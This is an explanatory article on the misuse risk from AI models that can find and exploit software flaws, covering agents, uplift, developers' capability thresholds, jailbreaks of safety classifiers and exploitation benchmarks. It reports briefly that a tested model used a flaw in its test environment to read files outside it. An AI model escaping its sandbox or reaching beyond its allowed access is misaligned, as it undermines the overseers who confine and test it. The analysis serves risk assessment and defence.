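# Misuse risk from AI models that can exploit software flaws on request

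## What it means for a model to exploit a flaw on request

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, including computer code, in response to written requests. During 2025 and 2026, the strongest of these models became good at finding security flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, which few people can do. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both sell access to models with this skill. People who protect computer systems can ask these models for help, as can people who want to break into them. Misuse risk is the chance that an intruder uses this help to do damage.

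### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Nearly all software contains mistakes, most of which are only annoying. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not want, such as leak data or stop working. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to secure widely used software, describes a vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. For 27 years, OpenBSD contained a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine.

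An exploit is the code, or the sequence of steps, that makes use of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the OpenBSD flaw, also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart from one another, but it tried to build an exploit and failed. The number of vulnerabilities found, which company announcements tend to lead with, is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks have become possible.

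A patch is a correction that developers send out and owners then have to install. A zero-day is a flaw the developers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it, and even an owner who installs every update is exposed. An N-day is a flaw that is public but still open on many machines because their owners have not installed the patch. An attacker can study the patch to see roughly where the flaw was and work backwards from there. A Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and few organisations update their machines that fast.

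This is also why people who find flaws in good faith usually tell the developers privately, wait for a patch, and then publish. Carlini and colleagues set themselves a limit of 135 days between the private report and publication.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot can suggest where a flaw might be, but the user has to test the suggestion. An agent is a model that can use tools to open files and run programs. It reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes working for hours without anyone watching.

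The Anthropic researchers used a simple version of this. They put a program and its source code in a container, a closed computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration exploit. A fresh copy of the model read the write-up and judged whether the flaw was real and serious.

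Running the program is the crucial step because it lets an agent check whether a suspected flaw is real. Language models state false things with confidence, and a chatbot's list of suspected flaws may be mostly wrong. A crash is much stronger evidence. For errors in how a program handles memory, which made up most of what the researchers looked for, standard tools separate real bugs from imaginary ones. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all were real. That record probably overstates the method's reliability a little, because some flaws cause no crash, such as a mistake in the rules about which customer may see which account, and an agent has less evidence for checking those.

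The loop also changes who can do this work. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, with no count of failed attempts, and the engineers were using the model without safeguards.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much further a model takes a person than the tools they could otherwise use. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) measures it by what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while working code leaves only the target to find. By that measure, the agent matters more than any particular piece of security knowledge in the model, because it takes over the trial and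 error that used to require an expert.

### Ability, inclination and intent

A model's ability to break into a hospital's computer systems is different from its inclination to do so if asked, meaning the way its training has disposed it to respond. Both are different from the user's intent, which is what the user plans to do. People constantly conflate the three in public discussion, which causes a good deal of confusion.

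Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and add that the same improvements made the model better at patching. If they are right, a developer cannot easily leave out the ability to write exploits and keep the model's other abilities.

A model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it, so testers measuring ability try to prevent refusals. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied their release, states which configuration produced each result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the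 institute also explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. A high score under those conditions is evidence of what the model can do for a determined user. It doesn't show whether the model would attack anything unasked, or how it would respond to an ordinary customer with the safeguards on.

A model's inclination to exploit flaws has to be tested separately from its skill at doing so. The main test is whether the model refuses requests it judges harmful, as it has been trained to do. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation it could not check. Inclination also covers what a model does without being asked, which is a separate problem from misuse but relies on the same skill. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test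 environment to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Intent is the hardest of these to determine, as a port scan shows. A port is a numbered point at which a computer can accept connections over a network, and a port scan lists the ones that are open. Oathout and colleagues compare ports to doors. Suppose the owner of a small company asks a model to scan the company's network and list the open ports so that she can close the ones nobody needs. An intruder who wants to know which door to try could type the same request with the same network address. The correct answer would be the same for both, and the scan would look the same to anyone watching the network.

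A legitimate request differs from a harmful one in whether the user has permission. OpenAI limits its programme for security work to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test, and the sentence about the port scan doesn't show which of these applies, if any. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 likewise separate legitimate from harmful cases of the riskier kinds of security work by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The user can claim to be a penetration tester, someone whom an owner hires to attack a system and find its weak points, but an intruder can make the same claim.

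Exploiting software flaws is a dual-use skill, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. Some dual-use requests are less worrying than others. Anthropic puts scanning publicly accessible systems in its low-risk category, which seems right, since free programs have done this for decades. But riskier requests can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix them or from a thief with somebody else's code. A model cannot verify that the code belongs to the person asking.

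Some requests make harmful intent clear, such as when a user names a victim or asks for help stealing passwords. A long conversation can also expose a plan that no single message would. The hard cases are the many ordinary technical questions in between, which Oathout and colleagues say come overwhelmingly from developers, students and defenders. They give no figure, but the claim is plausible, and it makes security unlike most other areas of AI safety. They argue that in those areas, few of the users who want hazardous specifics have a good reason to get them, so refusing by habit does little harm. In security, the same habit mostly turns away people who fix flaws.

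### One model, two releases

A developer who can't remove the ability to exploit flaws or know what a user intends can still decide what each user can access. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example. They are one model with two names in the sense that they have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.

The difference between Fable and Mythos lies in their safeguards, or measures against misuse. Fable comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and can stop the main model from answering. When they detect one, an older and weaker Claude model usually answers instead. For Mythos, Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards and limits access to organisations it has vetted.

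Test scores show the separation between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the latest pair's results differ because of tasks on which Fable's safeguards step in. The gap is tiny on a test of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, but in cybersecurity it can be total. When Anthropic ran its attack tests on Fable 5 in June 2026 with the classifiers blocking, the model made no progress, though nobody in those tests was trying to get round the safeguards. The ability was still in the weights, so a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, only has to give the user access to skills the model already has.

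Availability also varies by field and by product. News reports such as Gangwar (2026), *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, tend to describe Mythos as the version without the safeguards, which is a fair shorthand but omits these differences. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic was relaxing the biology safeguards for vetted life scientists, while the equivalent for security teams was still to come through its verification programme. Meanwhile, any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan could use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Those businesses get some of the benefit of the model's ability without direct access to it.

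Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first version for the general public, together with Mythos 5. It soon suspended access to both and later restored it. Version 5.1 of both models followed on 1 September, again with Fable open to all and Mythos limited to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic released the current versions on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

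### The evidence and who produces it

The case for taking this risk seriously rests partly on argument, mainly that attackers have more to gain from a more capable model. Tests of ability support the case by measuring what models do with the safeguards off. Tests of safeguards measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. They are better at revealing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones, because a failed attempt shows only that those testers could not find a way through in the time they had. Case reports describe real attacks, but only those that someone noticed and chose to publish. Forecasts extend past trends, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that those trends will continue.

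Much of this material comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Any resulting bias is hard to correct for because companies can benefit from both alarming and reassuring results. Evidence that a model is dangerous supports the case for restricting it but also advertises its capabilities, and evidence that safeguards work helps sell the public version.

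Secrecy adds to the problem, though there is good reason for it. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so the researchers withheld details of the rest and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short strings that work like fingerprints of a document. Once the full write-ups appear, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that they match what Anthropic held in April, but not that the flaws are as serious as the company believes.

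Outsiders can also have a stake in the results. Oathout and his co-authors write for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers. AISI has no model to sell, and its finding that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks with many steps is the best independent support for Anthropic's account of that model. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not tell from these tests whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

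## Why the risk is judged to grow with capability

Developers expect misuse to do more harm as models improve, even if safeguards go on blocking the same share of harmful requests. The argument is a multiplication. Start with the number of harmful requests, which depends on how many people want to attack something and how often they ask. Multiply it by the share of requests the model answers, then by the uplift, which here means the chance that an answer gives someone a working attack they couldn't have managed without it. Multiply again by the damage each attack does, and take off the part that defenders prevent:

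H = R × a × u × D × (1 − b)

*H* is the expected harm, *R* the number of harmful requests, *a* the share the model answers, *u* the uplift, *D* the damage per attack and *b* the share of attacks that defenders stop. Refusals and classifiers lower *a*. A more capable model raises *u*, and doubling *u* doubles *H* unless another factor falls.

### An example with invented numbers

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people send a model 10,000 harmful requests a month and its safeguards miss 1% of them. The model then gives 100 harmful answers. If 1% of those answers lead to a working attack, there is one attack a month. Now suppose the developer releases a more capable model with equally good safeguards, and 20% of its harmful answers lead to a working attack. The same 100 answers now produce 20 attacks. To get back to one attack a month, the developer would have to cut the harmful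 answers to five, which means missing only 0.05% of harmful requests.

So a refusal rate that holds steady from one model to the next is weaker reassurance than it sounds.

The example leaves out retries. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one wording will probably block similar ones, and a developer may close the account of a person who keeps trying. But a universal jailbreak, which works for a whole class of harmful requests, can push the miss rate close to 100% for everyone who has it. An average miss rate of 1% could therefore describe a model that fails at random or one that fails completely for a few people. The second case is worse if those few are the most determined.

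Someone refused by one company's model can also take the request to another, so some of the 9,900 refusals in the example prevent nothing. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that sophisticated users can already use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

The example also holds R and D fixed, though both could grow. A model that is good at attacks may attract more would-be attackers, and if their requests doubled, the 20 attacks would become 40. Damage is hard to average because a few attacks may cause most of it. Outsiders have no good estimates of most of these quantities, so they can't use the formula to predict losses, but it can help them find where they disagree.

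### How developers build threat models

To work out which gains in ability matter, developers write threat models, which describe who might attack, what they would attack, which steps they would take and where an AI model would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, sets out the usual procedure in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers typically start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and draw on past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017 and wiped companies' computers. They then lay out the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete, and ask what tools, skills and resources each step takes.

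Developers try to test models on the steps where attackers get stuck, so that a test score corresponds to something an attacker needs. For example, a criminal might be able to trick a hospital employee into opening a malicious attachment but be unable to get from that employee's laptop to the patient records. A model that writes more convincing emails would help him very little, but one that could get him across the network would let him complete the attack.

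Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes workshops in which its staff and outside experts look for new scenarios and then design tests for them. The scenarios distinguish high-skill from low-skill attackers and include both states and private groups. For each new model, Meta also picks comparable existing models and tracks the new one against them during development. All of this needs regular revision because, as the Forum points out, attackers keep experimenting, and a scenario built around last year's bottleneck may lead to testing a step that no longer stops them.

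A capability threshold turns a threat model into a rule that the developer must add safeguards or hold a model back once it can do a certain thing. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easy to check, but it tracks danger poorly. A limit on risk itself, stated as a probability or an amount of harm, would target the right quantity. However, the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Most companies have settled on ability as the compromise. In the formula's terms, they limit u because they can't measure H, and a limit on u doesn't account for how many people are asking.

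Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Good evidence can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and where OpenAI lacks such evidence, it has sometimes acted as though the model had crossed. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead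 of the company's monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

### Where six companies draw the line

The Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table condenses them and adds who carries out the attack in each. A "hardened" system is one that its owner has set up to resist attack.

| Company | What counts as crossing the threshold | Who does the work |
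|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift, beyond other public research or tools, in discovering new high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person, for instance with undergraduate-level knowledge of attacks |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | A person with the model's help, or the model |
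| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
| Meta | Automated break-in, from start to finish, at a company with best-practice protection; automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them; widespread economic damage through scams | The model in the two kinds of break-in; not specified for scams |
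| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against hardened targets | High: a person of low to medium skill. Critical: a low-skilled person, or an expert with ample resources for the hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from only a general goal | Mostly the model |

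Several of these documents have changed since. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold in the table word for word. Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February, so the table gives the earlier wording. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the second version of its framework on 8 April, and one change in it is relevant to the argument about existing tools below. OpenAI's governance document, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for cyber offence, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. In August, after the Astra finding, OpenAI announced that it would revise its original framework.

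Anthropic's case is the oddest because the company kept Mythos Preview from the public, yet the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyber attacks. The policy does list thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Part of the reason may be that it reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher bar than 50 deaths. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework with its own tiers, which a reader who looks only at the company's best-known safety policy would miss.

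The Forum sees a consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can run an entire attack without a human. But the Forum's own table shows less agreement among the companies. Only Microsoft explicitly mentions low-skilled attackers, while Amazon describes attackers who already have some training. Meta and OpenAI write mainly about automation. Google's single sentence mentions neither attackers' skill nor automation, and relies entirely on the company's estimate of harm. A model could plausibly reach one company's threshold months before another's without either company breaking its rules.

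The most important terms in the published thresholds are also the vaguest. Uplift has to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about how much that is. For example, it is unclear from the thresholds whether uplift is significant if a model cuts the time a beginner needs for an attack from a month to a week. In the invented example, a rise from 1% to 2% would double the number of attacks, yet it might look like noise in a test with a few dozen participants.

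OpenAI's framework defines High as requiring automation, but its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) sets a lower bar by also including models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. A company that waited for full automation could therefore miss much of the increase in harm.

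Another gap in the thresholds is that most of them concern what a model does for one attacker, usually an unskilled one. The Forum notes that few frameworks address the most skilled and best-resourced groups, which could do the greatest damage. The Forum also leaves open how to count uplift spread over many people. A model that made 10,000 novices slightly more dangerous might stay below every threshold and still lead to more harm than a model that made one gang much more dangerous.

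### Whether defenders keep up

The most hopeful objection to the argument is that a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who fix them. If better models strengthen defenses fast enough, the harm need not grow. Defenders can scan their code before they release it, when no attacker can see it, and they can get access to a model before the public does. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. Rescorla cites an argument from Mozilla's Holley that defects are finite, so defenders with good enough tools can eventually remove them.

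Google's framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the files of a model that reaches the cyber threshold. This is partly because Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to offset some of the harm from a theft.

Rescorla thinks Holley may be right in the end but that attackers have the advantage for now. Attackers have similar tools, are likely to find the same flaws, and can exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Maintainers of open-source software report that different researchers using AI are sending them the same flaws, which is some evidence that attackers would find them too. Mozilla's case is also a poor guide for most defenders, because Mozilla had early access to the model. Maintainers without early access can start looking for flaws only when attackers do, and an attacker needs just one unpatched machine to succeed.

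In the invented example, suppose defenders stopped half of all attacks before the better model arrived, so one attempt a month caused damage every two months on average. With 20 attempts a month, they would have to stop 97.5% to keep the damage from rising. Even a very large improvement, from 50% to 90%, would leave the damage four times as high as before.

One way out of the race might be to remove whole classes of flaws at once. Programs in older languages such as C often mishandle memory, and newer languages such as Rust prevent many of these errors. Rewriting large programs used to cost too much, but AI can now do it quickly. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which its developers moved to Rust in under two weeks with Anthropic's Fable model. He is unsure how much security such rewrites add, since engineers can't carefully review that much new code and have to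 trust it. Someone would also still have to do the rewriting for hospitals, power companies and small open-source projects, which he notes often have very little money for security.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs greatly between a browser maker with a security team and a clinic running ten-year-old software. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes AI speeding up both sides, with attackers moving to the next path each time defenders close one. That is a company's account of its own situation, and few organisations defend themselves as well as Microsoft.

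A developer that blocks more requests lowers a, but if many of those requests came from defenders, it also lowers b. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely hurting defensive uses. Achieving the 0.05% miss rate in the example might therefore do more harm than good.

### Whether skill is what attackers lack

Another objection is that most attackers don't need better exploits. Many get in with a stolen password or through a known flaw that nobody has patched. Rescorla notes that fraud by ordinary deception already succeeds without AI. Someone who can talk an accountant into transferring money doesn't need a zero-day. Other would-be attackers may hold back because they fear arrest or have no way to turn access into cash, and a model that writes exploits solves neither problem.

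This is a good argument against assuming that every answered request leads to an attack, but a weaker one against the claim that risk grows. Suppose that nine out of ten people in the invented example would lose their nerve even with a working exploit. The weaker model then produces 0.1 attacks a month and the stronger one produces two. Both figures are much lower than before, but the increase is still twentyfold. Growth would stop only if some other obstacle held back nearly everyone the stronger model equips.

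Agents also supply labour, which the objection neglects by treating a model mainly as a source of knowledge. According to the Forum, the expertise and availability of human operators limit the attacks that people carry out, while a fully autonomous system could work on many targets at once without a break. Skilled criminals, whose time is limited, would gain by being able to carry out more attacks. OpenAI's High threshold addresses this directly, since it depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling. Meta's scam threshold goes further and requires no skill with software flaws.

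A milder form of the objection accepts that misuse will grow but expects it to be noticed in time. The commentary on OpenAI's framework argues that misuse of a model sold as an online service is relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse does, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for the typical attack, but it assumes that victims discover the break-in, that somebody traces it to the model, and that the damage is gradual. An attack that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, can do most of its damage before anyone traces it to a model. Nor can anyone withdraw a model once its files are on thousands of computers.

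### Whether only added risk should count

Under the marginal-risk argument, a developer should answer only for harm beyond what existing tools already make possible, because free security tools and other companies' models will still be available if one company holds back. Amazon builds this into its threshold with the phrase "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Anthropic uses the same reasoning in a draft scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021. A model that identified the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but identifying it today gives them nothing new because ordinary scanners also find it.

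Asking how much risk is added to what is already available seems right for judging a single answer, since without this test a model would have to refuse to discuss anything in a security textbook. The test works less well for deciding whether to release a model, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten releases from different companies each raise the chance of a working attack by 1.9 percentage points (again an invented figure). Together they raise the chance from 1% to 20%, yet every company can truthfully say that it added little. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, each can even claim to add no risk, because attackers would still have the other model if either were withdrawn.

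Companies differ in how they account for rival models when judging risk. Under the earlier version of Meta's framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read strictly, that could exempt any model with an equally capable rival. The 2026 version changes the test to whether the model would "substantially contribute", which makes it harder to use competitors' models as an excuse. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so its threshold doesn't rise as other companies release models. However, Google does consider those models when deciding whether to release its own. Under its framework, if similarly capable models are public and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk.

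Anthropic moved towards the marginal view in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, reasoning that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may simply take the lead. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it. These rules cover the catastrophic risks in the policy, so they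 don't clearly apply to an ordinary wave of break-ins.

Even if the marginal argument is correct about what one company's refusals achieve, it gives no reason to expect total harm to stay level. In its framework, Google makes the related admission that it expects its own safeguards to protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

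## What models can do when their safeguards are off

A developer that sets a capability threshold needs to test its models with safeguards off, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers in Claude Fable 5.1 stepped in so consistently that it performed almost exactly like Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers in its place. That result is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer gets, but it shows almost nothing about the newer model's ability. For its published cyber scores, Anthropic therefore tested Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, with every safeguard off.

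Even with safeguards off, testers may underrate a model by giving it too little computing time or clumsy tools, or overrate the danger by giving it easier targets than real attackers face.

### Puzzles with a hidden flag

The oldest kind of test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from competitions among security professionals. Testers hide a secret string, the flag, inside a system with a weakness. A model that exploits the weakness can read the flag and report it, so scoring is simple. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

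Models' success rate on apprentice-level puzzles rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. OpenAI's models improved even faster on the company's own challenges, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice puzzles, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, but several rival models did about as well. Models differed more on the expert puzzles. No model had solved any of them before April 2025, and AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

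These percentages aren't comparable across organisations because the scoring rules differ. AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts works, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it would score 20% on that puzzle under AISI's rule and about 93% under OpenAI's. OpenAI's rule better fits an attacker who can retry without penalty, while AISI's better fits one who will be noticed after the first failure.

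A puzzle is also guaranteed to contain an exploitable weakness. Real software may not contain one, so much of the work is deciding where to look and when to give up.

### Flaws that are already public

Another kind of test uses real flaws that developers have since fixed. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 such flaws. The model exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had each flaw's public description, but only one without the descriptions. The well-known 87% figure mostly measures how well GPT-4 could use a discovery that someone else had already made and written up. With only 15 flaws in the test, each one changed the result by almost seven percentage points.

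CyberGym, a later benchmark, tests models on 1,507 past software flaws. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program but not its corrected version. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% at its launch, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic later changed how it ran the test and revised the Opus score to about 74%, which closed nearly half of the published gap.

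CyberGym is no longer very useful for comparing the strongest models. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so a perfect score isn't achievable. The instructions also don't make clear that the model must exploit the described flaw. When any crash counts as a success, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. Anthropic dropped the benchmark from its reports in September 2026 because scores were too close to the maximum.

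Its newer test, CVE Rediscovery, is named after the public catalogue of software flaws and covers 1,829 flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

In any test on public flaws, the model's training data may have included a description of the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a main reason for moving to flaws that nobody knew about. There is some evidence that this affects scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's published results, lists a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for browser flaws, but 39% on a version labelled June–August 2026. Newer flaws might be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Still, 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do against a newly discovered flaw.

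### From a flaw to a working exploit

The largest publicly documented jump in ability is in writing exploits. In early 2026, Anthropic researchers had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for flaws it had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla had fixed in the next version. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits.

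Anthropic then turned the experiment into a standard test. A model receives 50 groups of crashes and has five attempts at each group. It has to work out which crashes are useful, pick one and turn it into an exploit that can copy a secret file. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of the 250 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. The test targets only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. To take over a user's computer, an attacker would also have to get through the sandbox that confines a web page's code and the browser's other defences. Carlini and colleagues report one case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but they give no success rate.

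ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with the engine's standard protections on. It divides the route from a crash to full control into 16 steps and gives credit for partial progress. Anthropic ran the test once with a single uninterrupted attempt and once with an automatic message telling the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps without the message and 12.6 with it. Across both versions, it reached full control in 222 of 410 runs. The higher average with a generic message is a reason to treat such scores as minimums for what a model can do.

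On ExploitGym, a benchmark of nearly 900 software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% in OpenAI's results and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3%. These scores are lower than the other figures, but the highest achievable score may be only about 65%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to full control, even with the usual protections switched off.

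Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some people had judged the two models to be equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a later, much stronger version.

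The evidence that models are getting better at finding flaws is weaker. One of Anthropic's internal tests measures finding and exploitation together, using open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing such software. The model gets a starting point in a fully patched program, with no hint about any flaw. Anthropic grades the result on a scale from a simple crash to full control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found something in about 79–80% of attempts. They differed more in what they did with the flaws they found, with Mythos 5.1 achieving full control on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic had picked starting points where crashes were already known to exist, which may have made finding flaws too easy to reveal differences between the models.

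### What Mythos Preview found in real software

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it led with flaws the model had discovered rather than benchmark scores. A flaw that nobody has reported can't have been in the training data, so finding one is better evidence of skill than reproducing a known one. Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, Anthropic described several in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Mythos Preview found these flaws and combined them so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the flaws in all three projects before the announcement.

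The Linux case is probably the most worrying of the three for misuse, because the flaw could give an intruder full control of the machine, which the other two flaws don't easily allow. But the intruder would already need an account on that machine.

Anthropic also reported thousands of other serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had not yet fixed most of them, so outsiders had to rely on a sample. Carlini and colleagues hired professional security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers projected that, if this rate held, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. The rate might not hold, because their procedure sends the most serious reports to reviewers first, and a model could be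 more reliable on glaring flaws than on doubtful ones.

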